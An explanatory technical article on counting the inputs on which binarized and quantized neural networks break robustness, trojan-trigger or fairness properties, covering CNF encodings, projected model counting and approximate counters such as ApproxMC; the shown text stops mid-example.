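# Counting the Inputs on Which Binary and Quantized Neural Networks Fail

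## What is being counted, and why count at all?

Quantitative verification of a neural network means counting the inputs that make the network break a stated rule. Ordinary verification, the older and more common task, checks only whether any such input exists. When the inputs are strings of bits, there are finitely many of them, so an exact count exists. Computer scientists already have good tools for finding such counts because they have long studied how to count the solutions of logical formulas.

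### Networks made of bits

A neural network computes its output in layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed rule, called the activation, to the sum. The result goes to the next layer. Training sets the weights and biases. In an ordinary network, all of these are 32-bit floating-point numbers.

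A binarized neural network (BNN) allows its weights and activations only two values, +1 and -1. Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, introduced a method for training such networks. The neurons follow the sign activation: the output is one value if the weighted sum reaches a threshold and the other value if it does not. For a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b:

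output = +1 if w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≥ 0, and -1 otherwise.

Nothing depends on the names of the two values, and people who work with logic usually write them as 1 and 0.

A quantized neural network computes with low-width numbers, for example 4 or 8 bits. A BNN is the extreme case, with one bit per value. Quantization divides each real number by a scale, rounds the result to an integer and clips it to the permitted range. A signed 8-bit value, for instance, is one of the 256 integers from -128 to 127.

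Engineers accept the lost precision because these networks have to run on devices with little memory and power. A microcontroller, the small chip inside a sensor or a medical device, often has only a few hundred kilobytes of memory and a power budget of milliwatts, according to Abushahla, Varam and colleagues (2025) in *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers*. A million weights take up 4 megabytes at 32 bits each, 1 megabyte at 8 bits and 125 kilobytes at one bit, so only the one-bit weights would fit.

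One-bit values also simplify the arithmetic. The product of two numbers that are each +1 or -1 is +1 exactly when the two agree, so a neuron can compare two strings of bits and count the matches instead of multiplying. Using a program written for this trick, Courbariaux and colleagues ran a BNN for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 7 times faster than with an unoptimized program on the same kind of graphics chip, with no loss of accuracy. Harary, Sharoni and colleagues (2026), in *PiC-BNN*, built a dedicated chip that classifies 560,000 MNIST images a second on 0.8 milliwatts, at 95.2% accuracy. Its network has 784 input bits, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs.

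Despite these savings, Abushahla and colleagues report that networks below 8 bits still lag well behind full precision on complex tasks, and that most small chips have no native arithmetic for such narrow numbers. Many networks called BNNs are also only partly binary. Harary and colleagues point out that designers commonly leave the output layer, and sometimes the input layer, in full precision. BNNs are still attractive for verification because, as Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) note, a BNN without floating-point arithmetic has no rounding errors, and its behaviour translates directly into logic.

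### One neuron by hand

Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when at least two of its three input bits are 1. (In +1/-1 notation, all three weights are +1 and the bias is 0, so two +1s and one -1 add up to 1, which reaches the threshold, while one +1 and two -1s add up to -1, which does not.) The neuron outputs 1 on the input 111. A robustness rule could require that small changes to 111 not change this output.

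"Small" can be defined using Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two bit strings differ. The Hamming ball of radius k around a string contains every string at distance k or less. The ball of radius 1 around 111 has four members: 111, 011, 101 and 110. Each contains at least two 1s, so the neuron outputs 1 on all of them and the rule holds. Radius 2 adds 100, 010 and 001, on which the neuron outputs 0. These three are the violating inputs, the inputs in the region on which the rule fails. The violation density is the number of violating inputs divided by the number of all inputs in the region, here 3/7, or about 43%.

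A second neuron, one that outputs 1 only when all three bits are 1, makes a useful comparison.

| Radius around 111 | Inputs in the ball | Violating inputs, "at least two" neuron | Violating inputs, "all three" neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 7 |

At radius 2, checking whether a violating input exists gives the answer "yes" for both neurons, although the second has twice as many violating inputs as the first.

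Checking seven strings by eye is easy. For larger networks the work passes to programs that operate on Boolean formulas, and those programs mostly expect conjunctive normal form, or CNF: an AND of clauses, where each clause is an OR of variables or their negations. For the "at least two" neuron and radius 2, the formula has to be true for exactly the violating inputs. The output is 0 when no two bits are both 1, which takes three clauses. The input lies within distance 2 of 111 when at least one bit is still 1, which takes one more:

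(¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃)

Here ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". A SAT (satisfiability) solver is a program that either finds a solution to such a formula, meaning an assignment of 0s and 1s that makes the formula true, or proves that no solution exists. Given this formula, it might return the assignment 100 and stop, which settles the yes-or-no question. For radius 1, three clauses that together require at least two 1s replace the last clause. These contradict the first three clauses, so the solver reports that no solution exists.

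Model counting is the task of computing how many assignments satisfy a formula. In logic, a "model" is a solution, not an AI model. The formula above has three: 100, 010 and 001. One could count them with a SAT solver alone by adding a clause that forbids each solution it finds and running it again until it finds none. Here that takes four runs. With 10²⁰ solutions it would take far too long, so practical counters need faster methods.

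Dividing a count by the size of the region gives a probability. If one of the seven strings in the ball is drawn uniformly at random, it breaks the rule with probability 3/7. Dividing by all 2³ = 8 strings instead gives 3/8, the probability that a random three-bit string both lies in the ball and breaks the rule. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) divide by 2ⁿ for networks with n input bits, and they state explicitly that this gives every input equal weight. Most bit strings of the length of an image look like static, and a camera would hardly ever produce them, so the fraction of all strings that break the rule can be far from the failure rate a user would see. The strings in a ball around a real image are at least close to an input that does occur.

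### The yes-or-no question for BNNs

In the autumn of 2017, two groups independently used SAT solvers to check whether a BNN has an input with a given bad property. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, translated the network into a digital circuit and the circuit into a formula. They proved that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Trying every input is impractical because 1,000 input bits give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases, but a SAT solver can often find the answer much faster.

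One of their networks classified traffic signs from 2,352 input bits, with three hidden layers of 500 neurons. A solver checked whether any image scores highly for two different signs at once. With the threshold at 40% for both signs, it found such an image in under 11 minutes. At 95%, it proved after 31 minutes that none exists. At 60%, it ran for 90 minutes and reached no answer. The proof at 95% is a strong result because it covers every possible input. The image found at 40% is much weaker evidence because it is only one of 2²³⁵² possible inputs, and the solver's answer would have been the same whether there was one such image or too many to list.

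*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) gives an exact Boolean encoding of a BNN and uses it mainly to check robustness. One test used 200 images of digits on photographic backgrounds, all classified correctly by the network, and checked whether small shifts in the pixels' grey values could change the answer. With shifts of at most 1 per pixel, the plain SAT method settled 191 images within the limit of 300 seconds each and certified 138 of them as robust. It settled 107 and certified 20 with shifts of up to 3, and settled 104 and certified 3 with shifts of up to 5.

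At the largest shift, 101 of the 104 settled images had a violating input. Narodytska and colleagues point out that some proofs that succeed at a shift of 1 run out of time at larger shifts, so the 96 unsettled images may well include additional robust ones. Still, a test that finds a violating input for nearly every image it settles no longer separates good cases from bad ones.

### Why existence alone says little

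Baluta and colleagues argue that one should expect some failures from a trained network. Training is a random process that makes a network right on most inputs, and developers usually claim only that a property holds with high probability. Finding one violating input in a large region does not refute that claim. To test it, one has to know how common violating inputs are.

They also draw on research into adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Several studies had concluded that such inputs follow from ordinary classification error and need no special explanation. In one of them, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) computed the probability that a network misclassifies each test image in CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, after random noise is added. Even networks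 trained on noisy images made many errors on noisy versions of most test images. These networks were not binarized, so the result applies to BNNs only by analogy, but the reasoning does not depend on how many bits a weight has.

Around an image of 100 black-or-white pixels, the Hamming ball of radius 2 contains 5,051 images and the ball of radius 5 contains 79,375,496. A SAT solver that finishes its search will correctly report that the larger ball contains a violating input whether the network errs on one in a million of the images in that ball, which is about 79, or on a third of them. It will report that there are none only if the network is right on every image in the ball.

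A serious objection to counting is that attackers do not draw inputs at random. Someone who wants a stop sign misread will search for a violating input, and one is enough. A proof that none exists is then more useful than any count, and Narodytska and colleagues present as the main advantage of their method that no attack technique can succeed within the certified region. A low density offers no such guarantee, and the rare violating inputs might even be easy to find. But the objection holds only when such a proof can be obtained. Once the solver has found a violating input in each of two networks, the yes-or-no method gives an engineer no basis for choosing between them. Six years later, Yang and colleagues still gave the same reason for counting, calling purely yes-or-no queries "potentially uninformative" because the existence of adversarial inputs is expected.

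Counting for BNNs began in 2019, when Baluta and colleagues expressed the question "how often does this network break this rule?" as a model-counting problem and built NPAQ, a tool that estimates the count with a proven bound on the error. They applied it to robustness, trojans (hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a network) and fairness. A yes-or-no answer is of very little use for fairness. If a network predicts people's incomes, an auditor learns little from one pair of people who differ only in gender and receive different predictions. The auditor wants to know for how many of the possible people a change of gender changes the prediction.

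## How does a network become a formula whose solutions can be counted?

To count the people whose prediction changes when their gender is changed, a program needs a Boolean formula from which it can recover exactly that number. Baluta and colleagues construct one in two stages. First they rewrite every neuron as a statement of the form "the output is 1 exactly when at least k of these literals are true", where a literal is a bit or its negation. Then they translate those statements into clauses. The first stage closely follows Narodytska and colleagues, who needed a SAT solver to find only one solution. The second stage takes more care, because some translations that work for finding a solution give the wrong count.

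### Folding a neuron into one threshold

A trained BNN usually does a little more arithmetic than the neurons described so far. Between the weighted sum and the sign activation comes batch normalization, a step that rescales each neuron's sum to make training more stable. If t is the weighted sum plus the bias b, batch normalization turns it into

α(t − μ)/σ + γ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of t during training, and α and γ are two further numbers that training adjusts. All four are real numbers, and so is the bias, so this part of a BNN is not binary at all. After training, however, they are constants, and the neuron only has to check whether the result is at least 0. If α is positive, moving the constants to the right-hand side gives an equivalent test:

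w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ μ − b − γσ/α

The inputs here still take the values +1 and -1. Substituting xᵢ = 2zᵢ − 1 replaces each one with a bit zᵢ, which is 1 or 0. A term with weight +1 becomes 2zᵢ − 1. A term with weight -1 becomes 1 − 2zᵢ, which equals 2(1 − zᵢ) − 1, and 1 − zᵢ is simply the value of ¬zᵢ. Every term is therefore twice a literal, minus 1. If L of the n literals are true, the whole sum is 2L − n, and the neuron outputs 1 exactly when L ≥ k, where

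k = ⌈(n + μ − b − γσ/α) / 2⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. This condition on L is a cardinality constraint: at least k of a list of literals are true.

Baluta and colleagues work through a neuron with weights 1, 1, 1 and bias -2. Its batch-normalization values are α = 0.8, σ = 1, γ = 2 and μ = -0.37. The test on the ±1 inputs is

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ -0.37 + 2 − 2/0.8 = -0.87

In bits, this becomes 2(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) − 3 ≥ -0.87, or z₁ + z₂ + z₃ ≥ 1.065. A sum of bits is a whole number, so it is at least 1.065 exactly when it is at least 2. This rounding is exact, although Baluta and colleagues call it a "sound approximation". (Floating-point error could matter only in computing k, if the value before rounding were almost exactly a whole number.) The threshold 2 replaces the neuron's five real-valued parameters and gives the same "at least two of three" neuron as the earlier example, which had a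 bias of 0 and no batch normalization.

A negative weight becomes a negated input. In one of Narodytska and colleagues' examples, the weights are 1 and -1, with b = -0.5, α = 0.12, σ = 2, γ = 0.1 and μ = -0.1. The formula gives 0.37, which rounds up to k = 1. The neuron is therefore on exactly when z₁ + (¬z₂) ≥ 1, so it is off only on the input 01.

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) also covers the cases where α is not positive. A negative α reverses the inequality, so the neuron counts the negated literals instead, with threshold ⌈(n − μ + b + γσ/α)/2⌉. If α is 0, the neuron's output depends only on the sign of γ.

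### Comparing classes in pairs

The output layer computes a score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. A score is again a weighted sum plus a bias. It is not a bit, though, and writing it out in binary would make the formula much larger. Narodytska and colleagues avoid this by comparing the classes two at a time. Class i scores at least as high as class j when

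(wᵢ₁ − wⱼ₁)v₁ + … + (wᵢₙ − wⱼₙ)vₙ ≥ bⱼ − bᵢ

where v₁ to vₙ are the ±1 outputs of the last hidden layer. The output weights must be ±1 too, so each difference is 2, 0 or -2. A neuron to which both classes give the same weight drops out of the comparison. Suppose the weights differ at d neurons, and take the literal vₚ where class i has weight +1 and ¬vₚ where it has weight -1. If L of these d literals are true, the left-hand side is 4L − 2d, and the condition becomes L ≥ d/2 + (bⱼ − bᵢ)/4. This is another cardinality constraint.

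For instance, let class 1 have weights 1 and -1 and bias -0.5, and let class 2 have weights -1 and 1 and bias 0.2. Then d is 2 and the threshold is 1.175, which rounds up to 2, so class 1 wins only if the first neuron is on and the second is off.

An extra variable for each comparison records its result, and the network predicts class i when class i wins all of its comparisons. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs. Narodytska and colleagues assume that no two scores are equal. This is a bit risky for counting, because two tied classes would both win and the same input could count towards both. Zhang and colleagues give the tie to the class that comes first in the list. A later class then has to score strictly higher than an earlier one to beat it, so they add 1 to the threshold whenever it is a whole number.

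### A network small enough to check

Baluta and colleagues illustrate the first stage with a network that has three input bits, five hidden neurons and one output bit. From here on, x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for bits.

- v₁ is on exactly when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2
- v₂ is on exactly when x₁ + (¬x₂) + x₃ ≥ 1
- v₃ is on exactly when (¬x₁) + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1
- v₄ is on exactly when x₁ + x₂ + (¬x₃) ≥ 1
- v₅ is on exactly when (¬x₁) + (¬x₂) + x₃ ≥ 1
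- the output y is 1 exactly when v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅ ≥ 5

"At least one of three" is an OR, so each of v₂ to v₅ is off on a single input. "At least five of five" is an AND, so the output is 1 only when every hidden neuron is on. (The preprint prints v₅ in two ways. The one above reproduces the paper's truth table. The other, with x₂ and ¬x₃ in place of ¬x₂ and x₃, would switch the neuron off on 101 instead of 110.)

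They then imagine an attacker who wants the network to output 0 whenever x₃ = 1. This condition is the trigger, a pattern the attacker can stamp onto any input. The attacker changes one weight to 0, so that v₁ ignores x₂ and is on exactly when x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2. The definition of a BNN doesn't strictly allow a weight of 0, but the cardinality constraint just has one fewer literal.

| Input x₁x₂x₃ | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | Original output | v₁ after the change | Altered output |
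|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Four inputs carry the trigger. The original network outputs 0 on one of them, 001, while the altered network outputs 0 on two, 001 and 011. A yes-or-no check would give the same answer for both networks.

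A different attack sets all the weights of v₂, v₃ and v₄ to 0 and leaves those neurons permanently on. This does not change the outputs on any input because, as the table shows, v₁ is already off on every input that switches off v₂, v₃ or v₄. The count stays the same even though nine weights have changed, which is a good argument for counting over the network's behaviour rather than inspecting its parameters.

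### From thresholds to clauses

Turning "at least k of n" into clauses is easy when k is 1 or n. The first case is an OR, which is one clause, and the second is an AND, which is n clauses with one literal each. For values in between, one can write a clause for every group of n − k + 1 literals, because at least k of the n literals are true exactly when every such group contains a true one. "At least 2 of 3" needs three clauses this way, but "at least 50 of 100" needs almost 10²⁹. As *Encoding Linear Constraints into SAT* (2020) points out, the number of clauses grows exponentially if the encoding uses no extra variables.

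Practical encodings therefore add helper variables, which hold intermediate results. Narodytska and colleagues use a sequential counter. It goes through the literals in order, and a helper variable r(i, j) is true exactly when at least j of the first i literals are true. This happens if at least j of the first i − 1 were already true, or if at least j − 1 were and the i-th literal is true as well:

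r(i, j) ⇔ r(i−1, j) ∨ (ℓᵢ ∧ r(i−1, j−1))

The symbol ⇔ means "exactly when". The last helper variable, r(n, k), is the value of the neuron. For a threshold of 50 out of 100 literals, this encoding uses 5,000 helper variables, each with a few clauses.

Baluta and colleagues chose a more compact design based on sorting. A sorting network takes n bits and puts the 1s first, so its k-th output is 1 exactly when at least k inputs are 1. It consists of comparators, which each sort two bits, arranged to perform a merge sort. They use a version called a cardinality network, which omits the parts that only affect outputs beyond the k-th.

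For inputs x₁ and x₃, a comparator has two outputs. The output y₁ should be 1 if at least one input is 1, and y₂ should be 1 if both are. The encoding uses three clauses:

(x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬y₁) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬y₂) ∧ (x₃ ∨ ¬y₂)

*Compact and Efficient Encodings for Planning in Factored State and Action Spaces* (2018) uses the same three clauses to encode BNNs for automated planning. They work in only one direction, forcing an output to 0 if too few inputs are 1 but never forcing an output to 1. *A comparison of encodings for cardinality constraints in a SAT solver* (2018) notes that an "at least" constraint needs only this direction, so a SAT user can leave out the other half of the clauses.

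### Why the count can come out wrong

To impose the attacked neuron's condition, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2, the encoder adds the clause y₂ to the comparator. The clauses then force x₁ and x₃ to be 1, but y₁ can be 0 or 1, so the formula has two solutions even though only one setting of x₁ and x₃ satisfies the condition.

This formula works for a SAT solver because it has a solution exactly when the original condition has one, which makes the two equisatisfiable. But a model counter returns twice the correct count because the helper variable is free.

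Dividing by 2 for each helper does not correct this. If the condition is x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1 instead, the encoder adds the clause y₁. The inputs 01 and 10 force y₂ to be 0 and give one solution each, while 11 leaves y₂ free and gives two. The formula therefore has four solutions, but only three inputs satisfy the condition. The number of free helpers also varies from input to input in a large network, so the raw count depends on the encoding as well as on the number of inputs that satisfy the condition.

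### Counting only the input bits

Projected counting solves this problem by counting the distinct combinations of values that solutions give to a chosen set of variables. The two solutions of the first comparator formula are the same when projected onto x₁ and x₃, so the count is 1. The second formula correctly gives 3.

This works only if the helpers introduce nothing worse than duplicates. Baluta and colleagues state the requirement as a property they call equi-witnessability. (In the conference version of the paper, Baluta and colleagues renamed it "equicardinality".) Let φ be the original formula and ψ its translation, which uses the variables of φ and possibly some helpers. The translation is equi-witnessable if

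- every solution of φ extends to at least one solution of ψ, and
- every solution of ψ, after one deletes the helper values, is a solution of φ.

We can delete the helper values from every solution of ψ and merge any duplicates. The resulting set contains every solution of φ by the first condition and nothing else by the second. It is therefore the set of solutions of φ, so the translation preserves the count.

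A network's formula is an AND of many constraints, so the translations of the individual constraints must also combine into a translation of the whole formula. The conjunction lemma guarantees that if ψ₁ is an equi-witnessable translation of φ₁ and ψ₂ of φ₂, and ψ₁ and ψ₂ share only variables of the original formulas, then ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ is an equi-witnessable translation of φ₁ ∧ φ₂. Any solution of φ₁ ∧ φ₂ extends separately to solutions of ψ₁ and ψ₂. These agree on the original variables and share no helper variables, so they combine into a single solution of ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂.

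Without the condition about sharing, the count can be wrong. Let φ₁ = a, with translation a ∧ h, and φ₂ = b, with translation b ∧ ¬h. Each translation is equi-witnessable by itself. But a ∧ b has one solution, while the conjunction of the translations has none, because h would have to be both 1 and 0. An encoder must therefore give every neuron its own set of helpers.

Neighbouring layers share the variables that stand for the hidden neurons. The lemma still applies as long as these variables belong to the original formulas, which here are the cardinality constraints. Baluta and colleagues deal with these variables separately. The input bits determine the first hidden layer, the first layer determines the second, and so on up to the output. Each input therefore goes with exactly one setting of the neuron variables, so projecting onto the input bits alone gives the same count as including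 the neuron variables.

The paper's lemma about sorting networks concerns a constraint that has to be true, such as x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2 with y₂ set to 1, but a hidden neuron may be on or off, and the formula has to be correct in both cases. With only the three one-way clauses, x₁ = x₃ = 1 is compatible with y₂ = 0. If y₂ served as the value of v₁ in the altered network, the formula would then also accept the inputs 101 and 111 with output 0, and the count of successful triggers would rise from two to four. Projection would not remove these false solutions, because it removes only duplicates. The encoder has to add the reverse clause, ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ y₂, which makes y₂ equivalent to the neuron's condition. Sequential counters avoid this problem because their equivalences fix the value of every helper variable, so even an unprojected count is correct.

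### Adding the property

The formula so far describes what the network computes. To count the inputs of interest, one joins it to a property P:

(y = f(x)) ∧ P(x, y)

A projected solution is then an input x whose output y satisfies P. For robustness, P requires that x lie within a given distance of a known input and that y differ from that input's label. The Hamming ball is itself a cardinality constraint. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the centre is 11100 and the radius is 2. An input differs from the centre wherever one of ¬x₁, ¬x₂, ¬x₃, x₄ and x₅ is true, so at most two of these literals may be true. Equivalently,

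x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + (¬x₄) + (¬x₅) ≥ 3

The label condition also takes little to encode. Narodytska and colleagues point out that it is enough for the correct class to lose at least one comparison, so the formula does not have to rank all the classes. For ten classes, this means nine comparisons and a clause. In the five-neuron network, the ball of radius 1 around 111 contains one input with output 0, 110. After the attack it contains two, 110 and 011.

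For trojans, P fixes the trigger bits and the target output. Each trigger bit needs one single-literal clause, such as x₃ = 1 above. All other input bits stay free, so the count covers every image that carries the trigger.

Fairness involves two inputs, so the formula contains two copies of the same network. In Baluta and colleagues' version, the copies receive different values of the sensitive feature (say, "female" for the first and "male" for the second), and further clauses make all other features equal. P can then require equal predictions, a higher prediction for the first copy, or a higher one for the second. The formula is about twice as large, but the number of free input bits does not double, because the first input determines the second. If x₁ is the sensitive feature in the original five-neuron network, there are four pairs to check, one for each setting of x₂ and x₃. Changing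 x₁ alters the output for only one pair, 001 and 101.

Baluta and colleagues store a feature with five categories in three bits, which leaves three of the eight bit patterns unused. They add clauses to exclude these patterns, because otherwise the count would include records that could not describe a real person.

A formula can also compare two networks by giving them the same input and requiring their outputs to differ. Narodytska and colleagues propose this for checking whether a network still behaves the same after compression. If the formula has no solution, the two networks are equivalent. Counting the solutions would give the number of inputs on which they disagree. The original and altered five-neuron networks disagree on one of the eight inputs, 011.

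The solutions can also be changes to inputs. For a set of images, Narodytska and colleagues combine one copy of the network per image, apply the same change to every image and require at least a given share of the copies to misclassify their images. A solver then looks for a change that meets this requirement, and projected counting would give the number of such changes.

### How large the formula becomes

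Most of the formula encodes sorting. *CNF Encodings of Cardinality Constraints Based on Comparator Networks* (2019) uses two helper variables and three clauses for each comparator. The odd-even network, a standard merge-sort design, has 1,471 comparators for 128 bits, so one neuron with 128 inputs needs 2,942 helper variables and 4,413 clauses, not counting the reverse clauses. A layer of 200 such neurons needs about 588,000 variables and 883,000 clauses. Each neuron needs its own sorted list because it negates a different selection of the bits they all receive.

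Larger building blocks can save some helper variables. According to *Encoding Cardinality Constraints using Generalized Selection Networks* (2017), a unit that sorts m bits directly needs m helper variables and 2ᵐ − 1 clauses. Sorting four bits this way takes 4 variables and 15 clauses, while using five two-bit comparators takes 10 variables and the same number of clauses. At 20 bits, the direct unit would need over a million clauses, so it is useful only for small pieces of the network.

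A cardinality network for a neuron with n inputs and threshold k uses on the order of n log² k variables and clauses. Baluta and colleagues call their encoding linear in the size of the network, with a total on the order of m·n·l + s²·n for l layers of m neurons with n inputs each and s output classes. This total treats log² k as a constant, but k is about n/2 for a neuron with a bias of 0 and no batch normalization, so the factor grows slowly as layers get wider. Adder circuits, which sum the literals in binary, need only on the order of n variables per neuron. Baluta and colleagues "strongly suspect" that these are also equi-witnessable, but do not prove it.

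The largest formulas in Baluta and colleagues' study had about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses, for networks with just over 50,000 parameters. Almost all of these variables were helpers, since the input images had only 100 bits. Writing out a formula took at most a minute, and nearly all the computing time went into the approximate counter. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that a few hundred neurons can produce millions of variables and clauses, and describes this growth as a major obstacle for solvers and counters. Some solvers, beginning with the one in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), avoid it by keeping each neuron as a single "at least k" constraint instead of translating it into clauses.

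## How can solutions be estimated without listing them?

However the neurons are encoded, there may be far too many solutions to list. No known method gives the exact count in reasonable time for every network. Approximate counters therefore add random conditions that discard most of the solutions, count the few that remain, and scale up that number to estimate the total. The error of this estimate has a proven bound.

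### Why exact counting is hard

In 1979 Leslie Valiant showed that counting the solutions of CNF formulas is #P-complete. The class #P (read "sharp P") consists of problems of counting solutions, where a computer can check each solution quickly. The #P-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Baluta and colleagues prove that counting over BNNs is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as these, by turning an arbitrary CNF formula into a BNN. A fast program for counting the inputs on which a BNN outputs 1 could therefore also be used to count the solutions of any CNF formula quickly.

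The network has one neuron for each clause and one output neuron. True is +1 and false is -1. A clause with m literals becomes a neuron with m inputs, weighted +1 for a plain variable and -1 for a negated one. The weighted sum is -m if every literal is false and at least -m + 2 otherwise, so a bias of m - 1 turns the neuron into an OR. (The paper gives the bias as m, but this makes the total 0 when every literal is false, which would switch the neuron on for all inputs.) The output neuron gives weight +1 to each of the n clause neurons and has bias -n. It is on only when all of them are on, so it computes an AND.

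Most clauses leave out most of the variables, but a weight of +1 or -1 cannot make a neuron ignore an input. Baluta and colleagues therefore give each clause its own m inputs, m·n in total, and connect each clause neuron only to those. A variable that occurs in two clauses then has two inputs, and the printed proof does not require them to be equal. For example, the formula (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b ∨ c) has four solutions. Its network has two inputs per clause, and each clause neuron is on for three of its four input pairs, so the network outputs 1 on 3 × 3 = 9 inputs. To get the correct count, the property P must also require the two copies of b to be equal.

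Every neuron can even stay connected to every input. Each variable gets two inputs, which P requires to be equal. A clause's neuron gives both copies the same weight if the variable occurs in the clause, and weights +1 and -1 if it doesn't, so that the copies cancel. For the clause (a ∨ b), the weighted sum is 2a + 2b, which is -4, 0 or 4, and a bias of 2 makes the neuron an OR. All weights are +1 or -1, and the count equals the number of solutions of the formula, so the theorem holds despite the slips in the printed proof.

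With a fast exact counter, we could tell whether a formula has a solution by checking whether the count is 0, so every problem in NP would become easy. *Approximate Model Counting*, a survey by Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, also cites Seinosuke Toda's theorem that a single call to a #P counter is enough to solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy efficiently. The hierarchy is a series of ever larger classes of problems that begins with P and NP. Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is trivial. If a formula contains no negations, setting every variable to 1 satisfies it, but counting its solutions is still intractable, as Zhang, Ge and Ma note in *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020).

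These results concern the worst case. They don't exclude a program that counts quickly for many of the networks people actually train.

Allowing a fixed absolute error does not make counting much easier. According to the survey, deterministic counting for formulas with n variables remains #P-complete even if the answer may be off by 2^(n/2 − 2) in either direction. For 100 variables, this allows an error of about 280 trillion. Practical counters limit the relative error instead.

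### What an approximate count guarantees

The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. If N is the true count, the counter returns a number c such that

N/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε)N with probability at least 1 − δ.

Baluta and colleagues use ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so each estimate lies within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability at least 80%. This probability comes entirely from the counter's random choices, since the network and the property are fixed. The guarantee holds regardless of which inputs occur in practice.

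If the estimate is c, the true count lies between c/1.8 and 1.8c with probability at least 80%. To conclude from this guarantee alone that one network has more violating inputs than another, their estimates must differ by a factor of more than 1.8² = 3.24. Even then, the probability that both estimates are within tolerance is only guaranteed to be at least 60%, because each may fail with probability up to 20%.

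Actual errors tend to be much smaller than the tolerance ε. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2013), in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter*, introduced the program ApproxMC and ran it with ε = 0.75 on 95 formulas that an exact counter had also finished counting. All 95 estimates were within the tolerance, and the errors added up to about 3% of the summed counts. That percentage mostly reflects the formulas with the largest counts. The formulas also came from areas such as planning and circuit design, so the result is encouraging for BNNs but doesn't guarantee the same accuracy.

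### Cutting the solutions down with random XORs

The theory behind ApproxMC goes back at least to 1983, when Larry Stockmeyer, building on a hashing technique of Michael Sipser's, showed that a count can be approximated in polynomial time with the help of an oracle, an imaginary device that answers certain hard logical questions in one step. This had little practical use because the oracle would have had to handle formulas with a huge number of variables. In 2006 Carla Gomes, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman replaced the oracle with a real SAT solver, but users had to find suitable parameters themselves, whereas ApproxMC needs only ε and δ.

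The basic tool is the XOR constraint, which specifies whether the number of 1s among some chosen bits must be odd or even. To make a random one, the counter flips a coin for each input bit to decide whether to include it, and one more coin to choose between odd and even. Because of this last coin, any given solution satisfies the constraint with probability 1/2. It satisfies m independent constraints with probability 1/2ᵐ.

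The "at least two of three" neuron, for example, has three violating inputs within distance 2 of 111, namely 100, 010 and 001. Suppose the coins select the first and third bits. If the number of 1s in those two bits must be odd, 100 and 001 remain, and doubling gives an estimate of 4. If it must be even, only 010 remains, and the estimate is 2. The two estimates average to the correct count, 3.

For a BNN, the count is a projected one, so the counter draws the XORs over the input bits alone.

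Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2016), in *Algorithmic Improvements in Approximate Counting for Probabilistic Inference*, gave the algorithm roughly its present form. For a formula with n input bits, it works as follows:

1. List solutions until their number reaches a fixed limit. If the list ends before that, return the exact count.
2. Otherwise, draw n − 1 random XOR constraints and put them in order.
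3. Find the number m for which the first m constraints leave fewer solutions than the limit, while the first m − 1 do not.
4. Multiply the number of remaining solutions by 2ᵐ and record the result.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new constraints, and return the median of the recorded estimates.

If the list in step 1 is empty, the solver has proved that the network never breaks the rule in the region, so for small counts the method also answers the ordinary yes-or-no question.

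The limit depends only on the tolerance:

limit = 1 + 9.84 · (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) · (1 + 1/ε)²

At ε = 0.8 the formula gives 1 + 9.84 × 1.444 × 5.0625, or about 73, so a run accepts at most 72 remaining solutions. The limit rises to 119 at ε = 0.5 and to about 1,300 at ε = 0.1. The 2013 version used a different formula, 2⌈3√e(1 + 1/ε)²⌉, which gives 52 at ε = 0.8.

### Counting to 16.8 million

In one robustness experiment, Baluta and colleagues changed five pixels in images of 100 black-or-white pixels. For one network, they report an average of 16,765,457 misclassified images. Suppose this is the true count for a single image and the tolerance is 0.8.

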